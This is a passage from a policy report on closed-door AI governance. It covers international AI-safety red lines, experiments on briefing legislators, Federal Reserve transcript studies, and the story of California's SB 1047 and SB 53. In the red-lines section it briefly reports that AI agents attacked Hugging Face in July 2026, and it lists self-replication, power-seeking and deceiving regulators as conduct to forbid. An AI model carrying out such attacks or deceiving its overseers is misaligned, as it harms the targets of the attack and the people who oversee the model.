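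In 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi announced in Beijing that official talks on AI would resume. Hass wanted diplomats to settle the agenda beforehand this time, and thought the most pressing subject was attacks on critical infrastructure. Edelman added terrorists' use of AI to make biological weapons, which Chinese participants had also raised, but he doubted that the presidents could discuss something so sensitive. Experts in unofficial talks, who cannot commit their governments, can work on that subject in the meantime.

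### Red lines with names attached

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are private meetings, but the series publishes a short statement after each one, with the names of those who support it. Leading Chinese and Western scientists attended the first in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, an English country house.

In Beijing in March 2024 the signatories, among them Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, agreed on five red lines. No AI system should:

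- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
- take actions that unduly increase its own power
- substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction
- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial loss or similar harm
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines

These red lines are more useful than most of the Asilomar principles because someone can check an event against them. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, people could argue about whether the damage was serious enough to cross the line on cyberattacks, but they could not have argued much about whether the agents were "beneficial". Words such as "unduly" and "substantially" are still open to interpretation, and the scientists could not bind any company or government. At their Shanghai meeting in July 2025, they asked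 governments to agree on red lines that outsiders could verify, and asked developers to show that their systems were safe before deploying them.

A published list of signatories shows who supports a statement, which the Asilomar percentages do not. The list doesn't show whether a guest argued against a red line and declined to sign, or whether the group dropped a stricter version to keep everyone's support. A one-paragraph note describing the dissent could supply much of this information without identifying anyone.

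AI companies have held talks that left even less of a public record. In January 2024 the *Financial Times* reported that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had met Chinese experts, including some from Tsinghua, in Geneva in July and October 2023. The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation, arranged the meetings. The companies had good reasons to talk to Chinese experts about dangers that both countries face, and commercial reasons to influence what rules either government might adopt. They published no joint text, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone made a proposal in Geneva or whether the talks improved it.

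## What controlled studies show about briefings, closed debate and trust

Most accounts of private meetings come from people who took part in them or paid for them, and nobody can say what the lawmakers would have done without the meeting. Researchers can estimate this in a controlled study by choosing at random which lawmakers get a briefing and comparing them with the others. Political scientists have run several such experiments in American legislatures, one of them with emails about AI. Other researchers have used an accident at the US Federal Reserve to study whether people argue more honestly in secret. Researchers have also studied whether the public accepts decisions officials reach in private.

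### Briefing lawmakers by lottery

Adam Zelizer, a political scientist, spent two years inside the legislature of an unnamed southern state. For the first of three experiments, described in *Legislating while Learning* (2018), Zelizer worked as an intern for the Veterans Caucus, an informal bipartisan group of members interested in former soldiers.

The experiment covered 76 of the 99 members of the lower house and 16 bills on veterans' affairs. Zelizer picked four bills at random for each member, met the member alone and explained what problem each bill addressed, what it would cost and which laws it would change. Zelizer left a short research report, told members the caucus had not endorsed any of the bills, and did not discuss which politicians or interest groups supported them. All 76 members agreed to a meeting, and 74 had one in person.

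Zelizer then looked at which members publicly added their names in support of each bill (cosponsored it). Members cosponsored 13.5 per cent of the bills they had heard about from Zelizer and 8.1 per cent of those they had not, a difference of 5.4 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.1 to 9.6).

Zelizer describes this as an increase of more than 60 per cent, which is correct but makes the effect sound larger than it is. The 76 meetings covered 304 combinations of member and bill. About 25 of these would have led to a signature without any briefing, and 41 did. The meetings therefore produced about 16 extra signatures, or roughly one for every five meetings. ControlAI's conversion rate of nearly one in two has no comparison group, so it can't show how many of the signatories would have signed without a briefing.

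One of the 16 bills contained a drafting error serious enough to provoke powerful lobbyists, and Zelizer's briefings on it were critical. The sponsor soon corrected the text. Even so, 62 per cent of the members who had heard the criticism cosponsored the bill and 76 per cent voted for it, compared with 78 and 93 per cent of the other members. Only about 20 members had that briefing, and Zelizer warns against reading much into a single bill chosen after the event. If the effect is real, showing people a flawed draft in private can leave them wary of the idea even after the flaw is fixed. The harm is similar to that of premature publicity, though among fewer people.

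The briefings mainly influenced members who already tended to agree with a bill's sponsor. Zelizer measured agreement by how often a member had cosponsored the sponsor's other bills. At an average level of agreement, 10.7 per cent of briefed members signed, compared with 5.1 per cent of the others. The briefings had little effect on members who had little in common with the sponsor. The pattern is statistically clear only when Zelizer measures agreement using signatures from the same session, which the briefings could have influenced. Estimates based on the previous session's signatures point the same way but are too uncertain to rely on.

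### Colleagues and caucuses

A second experiment tested whether briefing one member also influences that member's officemate. Some members shared an office, so Zelizer could compare those whose officemate had been briefed on a bill with those whose officemate had not. A briefed officemate had nearly 80 per cent of the effect of a direct briefing. This indirect effect appeared only for bills that reached a vote of the whole house, which suggests that members ask a colleague only when they have to take a position. Zelizer (2019), in *When one state legislator changes their position, expect others to follow*, concludes that lawmakers depend on one another so much that changing one mind can change several.

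Given this, García Martínez's habit of ending each meeting by asking for another name makes sense. This also means that an advocate who misinforms one lawmaker may misinform that lawmaker's officemate too.

In the last experiment, a caucus of new members from both parties discussed bills drawn at random. Discussion increased support for those bills, most of all among members of the party opposite the sponsor's. On bills the caucus had not discussed, members gave less support to sponsors from the other party than to sponsors from their own party whose general views were just as close to theirs. Discussion removed almost all of this gap. One-to-one briefings had persuaded mainly like-minded members, so a mixed group may be the better place to test an idea that needs votes from both parties. This result is less precise than the one on briefings, because there were many fewer bills than pairs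 of members and bills.

The setting made members unusually easy to influence. None of the state's 579 registered lobbyists represented veterans, and the legislature had abolished its joint committee on the subject. Nobody else was competing to explain the bills, all of which were meant to help a popular group. State lawmakers are probably just as short of expert staff on AI, but technology companies have plenty of lobbyists who can respond to a briefing the next day.

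### When the adviser is a lobbyist

One of the legislature's own temporary staff gave Zelizer's briefings. Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, tested whether the same information works when a lobbyist delivers it. They ran four experiments between 2016 and 2018, one in the southern legislature and three in a wealthier, more professional northern legislature.

| Experiment | Who gave the information | Members | Public support without it | Public support with it |
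|---|---|---|---|---|
| South, 2016 | Citizen advocate, in person | 81 | 16.3% cosponsored | 13.5% cosponsored |
| North, 2016 | College's lobbyist, by email | 210 | 2.9% tweeted | 1.4% tweeted |
| North, 2017 | The same lobbyist, by email and post | 206 | 3.4% tweeted | 2.4% tweeted |
| North, 2018 | Head of a trade association, by email | 196 | 0% tweeted | 0% tweeted |

None of the differences is statistically significant. Members who got the college's research report in both years were no more supportive than those who never got it.

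The southern experiment is the most relevant to private briefings because it took place face to face. The advocate, a disabled veteran and former legislative intern, met 22 of 24 assigned members. A Veterans Caucus staff member met 25 of the 29 members in a different random group and gave them the same information. Members cosponsored 26.7 per cent of the bills that the staffer explained, 10 percentage points more than the control group.

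Camp and colleagues conclude that the information can influence legislators but that legislators are cautious when it comes from a lobbyist. Their figures support this less firmly than their abstract suggests. The lottery had given the staffer more than a fair share of two popular bills. After they adjusted for this, the staffer's effect fell to 4 points, with a standard error of 3.1, so chance could easily explain it. The advocate's effect was minus 1.2 points, and the gap between the two people is also within the range of chance. The best evidence that the staffer made a difference is Zelizer's finding of a similar effect in the same legislature a year earlier.

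Camp and colleagues also review an experiment in which a phone call from an interest group did not make state legislators more likely to support its bill. In another, lobbyists who talked to legislative staff raised public support for a budget item by 12 points, but only if they took the staffer out to dinner. Talking in the capitol building had no such effect. A dinner is unlikely to make the facts more convincing, so the relationship probably mattered more than the information.

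These experiments are a narrow test of what AI advocates do. Three depended on an email asking politicians to post a tweet, which hardly any politicians did under any condition. All four concerned bills that already existed. Camp and colleagues point out that lobbyists may have more influence earlier, when they can help draft a bill or decide which problem the legislature takes up. Nobody in these experiments sent a draft to staff and counted how many clauses changed, so there is still no randomised evidence on limited circulation.

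The results give groups such as ControlAI and CeSIA more reason to explain why officials should trust them. Charbel-Raphael suggests becoming useful to officials first. An adviser inside the legislature, such as a nonpartisan research office, may not need to earn trust this way.

### Matching researchers with congressional offices

A trial in the US Congress tested a version of the useful assistant, with academics who study children and families as the helpers. *Lawmakers' Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*, by Crowley, Scott and colleagues, describes the Research-to-Policy Collaboration, a programme run by a team based mostly at Pennsylvania State University. The programme asks an office what it is working on and then puts it in touch with suitable researchers, who may write a factsheet, brief staff or suggest wording for a bill, but may not lobby. *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking,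 Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that an earlier pilot had not shown that the programme changed how lawmakers use research, so the team set up a randomised trial.

In 2019 a trial assigned 96 congressional offices by lottery to either the programme or a control group that got publicly available research material. It also assigned 226 researchers to the programme or to ordinary training in policy work.

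About six months later, staff in the programme's offices placed 7 per cent more value than the control group on research as a way of understanding an issue. They did not value it more as a direct basis for decisions, or for defending and attacking proposals. By then the offices had introduced 2,029 pieces of legislation. Of these, 405 concerned children and families, and 108 of those 405 contained language about research. Crowley and colleagues report that 23.3 per cent more of the programme's offices than control offices introduced a bill on children and families that contained such language. The groups did not differ in the six months before the trial, or in how many offices introduced any bill on children and families.

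This is good evidence that outside experts can change the text of proposed laws, which neither cosponsorship experiment could show. But the team counted a bill if its text referred to scientific evidence, reported statistics or called for a study, and a bill could do any of these while misreading the science. The team also ran the programme it was evaluating, and the finding about attitudes is one positive result out of three, with a p-value of 0.04.

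The programme would be harder to copy for frontier AI. Many university departments have studied families for decades, while the people who know most about the newest AI models often work for the companies that sell them. The programme also starts from what a legislator's staff already want to know. That works for questions about school software or deepfakes, but a staffer who has never heard of loss of control over AI won't ask about it.

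### Emails about AI

Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, who direct a research centre on AI governance at Purdue University, ran the only one of these experiments that dealt with AI (*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, 2024). In late 2021, they worked with a nonpartisan think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States. Some emails contained a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial-recognition error, or the growing competition between the United States and China. Others contained expert information and a factsheet. A control group got only a description of the think tank. The emails also varied in whether they stressed economic or ethical issues, and all of them included an invitation to a webinar that December.

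The researchers measured engagement by counting clicks on the links and webinar sign-ups or attendance. Their journal article, *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting*, reports that expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent over the control group and stories raised it by 34 per cent (30 per cent in their later summary). The two did equally well, as did economic and ethical messages, whichever party the legislator belonged to.

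Legislators in states that had not yet passed any law on AI were more likely to respond, which is encouraging for advocates with an unfamiliar idea. Those in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions were also more likely to respond. But many of the legislatures with the least information about AI lack the staff to read the email.

A click shows that a legislator was curious, but not that they understood the material, agreed with it or did anything afterwards. The experiment ended too early to test Leicht's fear that officials would remember an advocate's vivid story and forget the caveats. More recent research on attention points in the same direction. Brennen (2025), in *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention*, reports on Penn State research in which emails about substance use got more attention from policymakers when the senders drew on their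 personal experience of it.

The Schiffs' emails also went out a year before ChatGPT, when few legislators had a party position on AI to defend. By 2025 Daniel Schiff was studying how legislators come to take such positions. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, which he co-wrote, starts from the observation that early AI policymaking looked bipartisan, and combines a survey of 129 state legislators with case studies of debates in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. In an experiment on today's legislators, the sender's politics might well matter much more than they did in 2021.

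### Why a closed door might help or harm

Most of the cases in this report also rest on the assumption that people speak more freely in private, which political theorists have debated for decades. The Norwegian theorist Jon Elster compared the American constitutional convention of 1787, which met in secret, with the French assembly that began work in 1789 in front of a noisy public. He thought secrecy let the Americans think aloud and change their minds, while speakers in France competed for applause. But an audience also does some good, because a person who wants something for selfish reasons has to find a public-spirited argument for it and may then feel obliged to act consistently with that argument. Elster called this "the civilizing force of hypocrisy".

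Simone Chambers, writing in 2004, similarly distinguished two ways that debate goes wrong. In public, speakers flatter their listeners and protect their image, while in private they can settle for reasons that satisfy only the people present. Company executives meeting alone could agree quickly and frankly that no new rule is needed, without having to explain this to anyone who would be harmed by the lack of one. A closed meeting therefore needs a wider range of people than an open one, since nobody outside will raise the missing objections.

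David Stasavage modelled part of the argument mathematically in 2007. In his model, representatives who care about their reputation want to show constituents that they are loyal. If the debate is public, they may repeat what constituents already believe, even when they have learned that it is wrong. *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026) summarises this line of work as finding that no information gets through when the concern for reputation is strong enough.

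Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, draw two opposite predictions from economists' work on the same problem in committees of experts. If outsiders can see what each member contributes, members prepare better because they want to look competent (the discipline effect). But members who are unsure of their ability have a reason to agree with the group, since being the only person to get something wrong looks bad (the conformity effect). Confident members may do the reverse and exaggerate a disagreement to look clever.

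### The Federal Reserve's forgotten tapes

These theories are difficult to test because researchers usually can't observe a secret debate without ending the secrecy. The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, was a rare exception. Its staff had taped meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed that the staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, under pressure from politicians, the chairman, Alan Greenspan, revealed that the archives held full transcripts. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts, and future ones after five years. Researchers could then compare what members had said when they believed their words would stay secret with what they said afterwards.

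Greenspan had told Congress that publication would do harm. He said members needed to test "half-thought-through, but nonetheless potentially valuable, notions", and that publication would turn the record into "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". The argument for closed AI forums and the Chatham House Rule is very similar.

Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, tested his prediction. Formal votes against the chairman were rare, so they used the transcripts of 72 meetings between 1989 and 1997 to check whether each member spoke against the chairman's proposal. Members became less likely to do so after 1993, once they knew about the transcripts. But other things also changed after 1993, including the economy, so members may have had less to disagree about.

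Hansen and colleagues dealt with this by comparing newcomers with veterans. A newcomer has more to prove than a member whom everyone has watched for years. If concern for reputation explains the change after 1993, newcomers should have changed more than veterans, while a change in the economy would have affected both. The researchers used software to count how much members spoke and interrupted, and to sort what they said by topic. They also separated each meeting's discussion of the economy, for which members prepare in advance, from its more spontaneous discussion of what to do.

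Meetings as a whole became more scripted and less interactive. Both effects appeared where expected. In the prepared part, newcomers used more figures and covered a wider range of topics than before, relative to the veterans. In the spontaneous part, they interrupted less, kept to fewer topics and used less language of dissent.

To weigh better preparation against conformity, Hansen and colleagues adapted Google's original method for ranking web pages and measured whose topics other speakers later took up. Newcomers gained influence after 1993, particularly over Greenspan. Hansen and colleagues infer that the benefit of better preparation was at least as great as the harm from conformity. But influence over topics is an indirect measure, because a colleague may take up a point because it is fashionable or easy to answer. It also doesn't show whether interest rates were any better.

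Iaryczower and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate that. Their model, fitted to the committee's deliberations from 1970 to 2008, assumes that each member chose between a tighter and a looser policy with incomplete information, some personal bias and some concern for reputation. They estimate that, over the whole period, members recommended the right policy more often when they expected publication. Openness did better in recessions, but secrecy did better in booms. Openness helped mainly because members played down their personal biases to look competent and neutral, much like Elster's civilizing hypocrisy. The result depends on the model, including its simple division of the economy into booms and recessions.

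Calomiris (2020) contends that committee members now negotiate embarrassing disagreements before the meeting. From 1957 to 2013 the presidents of the regional Federal Reserve banks cast 241 dissenting votes and the governors in Washington cast 208. From 1994 to 2013 the presidents cast 72 and the governors 4. Publishing transcripts may therefore move the real discussion to places where it isn't recorded. Even a frank discussion may have little effect on the decision. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025), disagreement on the committee is pervasive, but the final decision has historically followed the chair's preference far more closely than any other member's.

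Federal Reserve policymakers are specialists with large staffs, who return to the same question several times a year and later find out roughly how the economy turned out. A minister's adviser working on AI policy may never have heard of a jailbreak. Hansen and colleagues theorize that people who doubt their own expertise are most likely to conform when others are watching, so the case for privacy should be stronger for such an adviser than for a central banker. ControlAI's experience of lawmakers asking "silly questions" in private fits this theory, although Eli Crane's remarks at the open House roundtable show that some politicians will ask such questions on camera.

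Experts at an AI meeting are more like the Fed's members, because a chief scientist or a campaigner can prepare and publicity gives them a reason to. This suggests keeping officials' questions private while publishing the experts' evidence. Schumer's forums partly did this: the Senate published the guests' written statements but not their spoken answers.

Publishing a record later is a possible compromise, and the Fed's members changed their behaviour even with a five-year delay. With that delay, however, a transcript of Schumer's doomsday session would come out in December 2028, when most of its technical claims would be out of date.

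### Reasons given afterwards

Jenny de Fine Licht, a Swedish political scientist, has run a series of experiments on whether the public accepts decisions made in closed meetings, which is a separate question from whether closed meetings produce better decisions. The experiments distinguish two kinds of openness. A government can let people watch it make a decision, or it can decide in private and then explain its reasons.

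In *When Does Transparency Generate Legitimacy?* (2014), de Fine Licht and three colleagues had participants read invented accounts of how representatives reached a decision in a school. The process was described as open, closed, or closed but followed by a careful justification. Openness increased acceptance of the procedure, but a good explanation after a closed meeting usually worked just as well. An open process did better only if the discussion people saw came close to the ideal, with speakers listening to each other and arguing on the merits, a standard few parliamentary debates would meet.

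De Fine Licht also found that openness helped less when a decision weighed human life and wellbeing against money, perhaps because people dislike seeing anyone make that trade. A government deciding how much risk of catastrophe to accept in return for economic growth would be making such a trade.

These experiments asked about fictional decisions with low stakes, and participants had no particular reason to distrust the decision-makers. In AI policy, by contrast, Musk, Altman and Zuckerberg have met with 65 senators behind closed doors. A justification helps only if readers believe it gives the real reasons, and they can't check that when the meeting left no record. Even if an explanation leads people to accept a procedure, the procedure may still be unfair to those who were left out of it.

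Explaining a decision is much easier than opening every meeting. The senators' roadmap, the OECD's new questionnaire and the Asilomar principles all appeared without an account of which ideas were dropped and why. Their organisers could have given one without naming any speakers, and de Fine Licht's evidence suggests the public might then have minded the closed doors much less.

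## California's placeholder bill and what followed it

In September 2023 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, published the outline of an AI safety law and asked for criticism, months before the legislature considered it. Critics of closed meetings ask for roughly this kind of openness, but almost nobody replied. The full bill, SB 1047, set off a bitter public fight, and the governor vetoed it a year after the outline appeared. A milder Wiener bill, SB 53, became law in September 2025.

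Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in December 2026 that the fight over SB 1047 had damaged AI regulation for years afterwards. If he is right, it is one of the clearest cases in AI policy of exposure discrediting an idea. The counterargument is that the fight put AI safety on the political agenda.

### An outline that almost nobody answered

Wiener, who represents San Francisco, became interested in AI safety through private gatherings. In *Sen. Scott Wiener on California Senate Bill 53* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025), an interview with two legal scholars, he recalled dinners and salons where AI researchers and founders worried that safety depended on the companies' voluntary pledges. *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post based mostly on accounts from anonymous supporters of the bill, adds that an ex-girlfriend of the blogger gave Wiener an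 early explanation of AI risk, which she had prepared in the car on the way to his office.

His outline, SB 294, was an intent bill, which cannot pass through the legislature at that stage of the year. Lawmakers use intent bills to start a discussion and then replace them with full text. This made SB 294 something like a trial balloon, except that Wiener put his name to it. Senator Scott Wiener's office, in *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, listed five main ideas:

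- Developers of frontier models would test them for dangers and tell the state what they would do if they found warning signs.
- A reviewing body would assess these plans and carry out audits.
- Developers who failed to take precautions would be liable for foreseeable harm.
- Cloud companies would check the identity of customers buying enough computing power to train a frontier model.
- California would build CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and small developers.

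Wiener had already consulted some experts, including the Alignment Research Center, a safety research group. After publishing the outline, he texted the link to venture capitalists and senior people in technology, including some he expected to dislike it. "You could hear a pin drop," he told Frazier and colleagues. He then sent a private draft of SB 1047 to several people, whom he will not name. Some never answered. Others said it looked reasonable, but some of them later opposed it.

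Wiener is defending himself here against the charge that he consulted only one side, but he made part of the claim in public, where the other side could contradict it. In his July 2024 open letter, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (Wiener, 2024), he told Y Combinator, an investor in start-ups, that it was among the first organisations he had contacted in 2023 and that he was still waiting for its detailed suggestions.

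The silence is easy to understand, because a busy investor has little reason to read a bill that cannot pass. The outline also lacked the details that people later fought over. The law firm Akin Gump pointed out in *California Senate Bill 294* (2023) that Wiener had not defined a "frontier" model, so a start-up could not tell whether the rules would apply to it. His office's description did not mention a duty to be able to shut a model down. That duty later alarmed open-source developers, who release models for anyone to download and modify. Saying that the private draft "looks reasonable" did not commit its readers to anything, unlike the signature that ControlAI asks of lawmakers.

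### From the outline to SB 1047

Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. In *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, his office defined which models the bill would cover, which the outline had not done. The duties would apply to models trained with at least 10^26 flop (basic arithmetic operations), which was more than developers had used for any existing model and would cost over $100 million. Developers would have to test these models before release and protect them from theft.

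Wiener had become more cautious about liability. He explained in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (Wiener, 2024) that only the state's attorney general could sue. He had rejected tougher ideas: a licence for releasing frontier models, automatic liability for any damage, and lawsuits by members of the public. Two months earlier, Bourgon had asked the US Senate to consider licensing, so SB 1047 already fell well short of what some safety advocates wanted.

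The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the youth group Encode Justice, and the progressive organisation Economic Security California sponsored the bill. According to Astral Codex Ten, Economic Security California contributed the idea of CalCompute. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio endorsed the bill. The California Senate Judiciary Committee held a hearing on 2 April. Wiener remembers the first three months as nearly silent.

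Several large accounts on X that favour faster AI development then attacked SB 1047. Wiener published his open letter on 20 May, and the Senate passed the bill the next day by 32 votes to 1.

### The fight in public

By August, opponents included Meta, Google and more than 130 start-up founders who had signed a letter with Y Combinator, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). Google predicted that California would become one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI. In *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz accepted that Wiener meant well but told him the bill would hinder investment and weaken the United States' lead.

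The most frightening claim was that developers could go to prison. The bill required some statements to the state under penalty of perjury, and Y Combinator told founders that they might be jailed for failing to foresee how someone would misuse their software. Wiener answered that perjury means knowingly lying under oath, so an honest mistake would not count. He added that the bill did not cover start-ups. Critics also claimed that requiring developers to be able to shut down a model would in effect ban open-source AI.

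Wiener compared the two camps to the rival gangs in *West Side Story* and told Fortune (2024) that he had not appreciated "how toxic the division is". His supporters contributed to the division. He later said that both sides had described a much bigger bill than the one he wrote, because opponents feared such a bill and supporters hoped for one.

The fight over SB 1047 also produced the detailed criticism Wiener had asked for in 2023. He made the $100 million training cost a separate condition, so that small companies would not become subject to the rules as computing got cheaper. A developer who heavily modified someone else's open model would take over responsibility for it. Developers would have to be able to shut down a model only while they still possessed it, and the board overseeing the new regulator would include someone from the open-source community. SB 294 had led to none of these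 changes in five months, and most of them came within a few weeks of critics attacking SB 1047 on X.

### Anthropic's bargaining

Amodei's account comes from a long post on X, which 凤凰网 published in full in Chinese translation in *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026). He was answering a critic of Anthropic's record after the company's draft text for a federal law leaked, so he had reason to present its earlier lobbying in a good light.

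He writes that Anthropic quickly concluded that the governor would almost certainly veto SB 1047 unless at least one large AI company was neutral or supportive, and that Anthropic was not then large enough to count. It also concluded that the large companies hated the bill far more than they hated ordinary legislation. He is fairly sure the original version never had any chance of becoming law.

For several weeks Amodei spent hours a day on the bill while running a company of 500 people. He asked other companies about their concerns, read sceptics such as the policy writer Dean Ball, and studied how laws had worked in other industries. He wrote several alternative designs for the bill and discussed them with Wiener's team. Anthropic's lawyers turned one into formal amendments, and Amodei wrote most of the letter proposing them. An investor responded with what Amodei calls mafia-style threats,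 demanding that Anthropic oppose the bill outright.

In *State Senator Scott Wiener on His Controversial AI Bill, SB 1047* (Frazier, Wiener and Patja, 2024), an interview published that August, Wiener confirmed the bargaining over the text. He said Anthropic had promised in writing to support the bill if he made certain changes, and that he felt positive about those changes. He was willing to give up the Frontier Model Division, the proposed state office for AI developers' reports. This was a small concession because the office's only power was to adjust the computing threshold after a few years. He was also open to narrowing the clauses on national security, where federal law might override the state's. He praised the software platform GitHub and even Meta for engaging constructively, and said a16z preferred to post on Twitter.

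The final text had no Frontier Model Division, as thezvi notes in *Guide to SB 1047*. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) reports that on 21 August Amodei told Governor Gavin Newsom that the new version's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain. He says he also phoned Newsom.

Another part of Amodei's story has no such confirmation. He says Anthropic tried to persuade other companies to soften their opposition and almost succeeded, but that they still found the amended bill too strict. Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed it to the end.

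### The veto

SB 1047 passed the Assembly by 49 votes to 15 and returned to the Senate, which approved the final version by 29 to 9. The noes were up from one in May, but the bill still had a comfortable majority after three months of hostile publicity. Opponents had released a poll with loaded wording. Astral Codex Ten reports that when the two sides agreed on neutral wording, 62 per cent of Californians supported the bill and 25 per cent opposed it. Wiener later remembered support as close to 80 per cent. Kevin Frazier, one of his interviewers, doubted that polls on such an unfamiliar subject mean much.

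Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, writing that rules covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. Astral Codex Ten dismisses this as an excuse, since opponents had complained that the bill covered too much, and instead blames wealthy technology investors close to Newsom, especially Ron Conway, who had helped him survive a recall vote in 2021. The evidence for this is circumstantial and comes from the losing side. But if the account is even partly true, private lobbying of Newsom helped defeat a bill that had passed the legislature, where both sides campaigned in the open.

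### A second placeholder

After the veto, Newsom appointed a working group of experts on frontier AI. Supporters of SB 1047 expected little from it. Astral Codex Ten objected that the first member Newsom named was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had written against the bill and whose start-up was backed by a16z. Wiener counted two opponents of the bill in the group and one person more sympathetic to it.

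On 7 January 2025 Wiener introduced SB 53, which also began as a placeholder. The first version, in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), was a single paragraph declaring an intention to legislate on frontier models, possibly using the working group's findings. Wiener then added the two least controversial parts of SB 1047, CalCompute and whistleblower protections, and waited for the working group. It published a draft report for comment that spring, and he put its recommendations into the bill.

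This placeholder had advantages over SB 294. The companies now knew that Wiener could get an AI bill through both houses. The governor, who had vetoed the last one, had chosen the experts himself, so anyone who wanted to influence the next law knew where to send objections.

| Provision | SB 294 outline, 2023 | SB 1047 as passed, 2024 | SB 53, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Developer gives it to the state | Required | Developer publishes it, or admits to having none |
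| Safety tests | Required | Required before release | No duty to test |
| Outside audits | By a state reviewing body | By independent auditors | Dropped |
| Ban on release | None | If the risk of catastrophe is unreasonable | Dropped |
| Ability to shut a model down | Not mentioned | Required while the developer has the model | Dropped |
| Liability for harm | For foreseeable harm | Attorney general can sue | Dropped |
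| Identity checks on large cloud customers | Required | Required | Dropped |
| State oversight | New or existing agency | Nine-member board | Emergency services office receives incident reports |
| Whistleblower protection | Not mentioned | Included | Included, even if the company broke no law |
| CalCompute | Included | Included, if funded | Included, but still needs funding |

SB 53's main requirement, disclosing a safety plan, had been in the outline since 2023. If one large company had told Wiener that autumn that it could accept disclosure but not liability, he would have known two years earlier roughly what could pass. After the veto, Ball advised advocates to split SB 1047 into smaller bills on audits, whistleblowers and transparency. SB 53 covers the last two.

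The bill required major concessions to pass. Alan Rozenshtein, Wiener's other interviewer, asked whether a company could comply by announcing that it had no safety policy. Wiener agreed that it could, and said he was relying on embarrassment to deter companies from doing so. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must publish their full policy, except for trade secrets, while smaller ones publish a summary.

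Amodei says Anthropic wrote an earlier, stronger draft that became one of the sources for SB 53, and that Wiener had to weaken the bill so that at least one other large AI company would stay neutral. When Wiener told Frazier and Rozenshtein how SB 53 came about, he mentioned the working group but not a company draft or such a deal. Both accounts may be true. The Decoder reports that Anthropic was the only major AI company to back SB 53 openly, which is consistent with a rival agreeing only not to oppose it. But Amodei does not name the company or the clauses it objected to, so the public cannot tell which concessions he means.

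### Did the fight damage the cause?

Amodei thinks safety advocates, his own allies, pushed a bill that was too strong and made it tribal on social media. In his view, they unintentionally helped create a lasting coalition against regulation, which did much to shape the politics of 2025 and 2026. He says Anthropic spent most of those years on the defensive, and he still believes its more careful approach would have been better. Lawfare quotes an earlier essay in which he similarly blamed "some of the least sensible voices" for dominating the debate through sensational social media accounts.

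The coalition Amodei describes does exist. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the government to withhold federal funding from states that adopt AI rules, and companies began what Claims Journal's *AI Regulation Battle Looms in California Despite Trump Threats* (2026) calls a lobbying blitz in Sacramento. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using regulation to hurt start-ups. Leicht's point that SB 1047's opponents can now regroup quickly also supports Amodei.

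The claim that the fight created the coalition is harder to support. Wiener says the opponents started the quarrel on X. Newsom vetoed the bill even though it included the amendments Anthropic had bargained for. Elon Musk's company xAI supported that version, but its support may or may not meet Amodei's test of having one large company on side. By August 2024 the Republican platform already promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI, a federal measure that Wiener had no part in.

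The opposite view is that SB 1047 made politicians take a position on AI safety. Wiener says it forced people to discuss what they meant by sensible guardrails, and why companies that had promised safety tests objected to a law requiring them. The bill also brought new allies, including the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the socialist magazines *Jacobin* and *Current Affairs*. SB 53 followed within a year of the veto, and New York and Illinois passed their own frontier AI laws. In 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against an attempt to block state AI laws.

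Some of Amodei's own evidence supports this view. He says the passage of SB 53 allowed Anthropic to promote stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and he credits the company with a key role in Illinois, whose law he calls the strongest in the country. SB 53 used parts of SB 1047 and the report of a working group that Newsom set up because he had vetoed that bill, so the lost fight contributed to results that Amodei counts as successes. He could reply that a quieter campaign would have produced a law like SB 53 a year earlier and with fewer enemies.

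That reply needs evidence about early 2024, before positions hardened. The most useful evidence would be company letters or memos showing that a large developer would have stayed neutral on a disclosure bill at that time. SB 53 can't settle the question, because by 2025 the companies had already faced a tougher bill, and a disclosure law may have looked moderate only by comparison.

Opponents' records would help to show when the coalition formed. Amodei's case would be much stronger if the donors and companies behind the 2025 campaigns first organised together against SB 1047, or cited it when raising money, and weaker if they were already working together against Biden's order. Legislators' votes would be easier to check. If the California senators who turned against SB 1047 between May and August 2024 went on to oppose milder AI bills, that would suggest the fight had changed their view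 of AI regulation as a whole.

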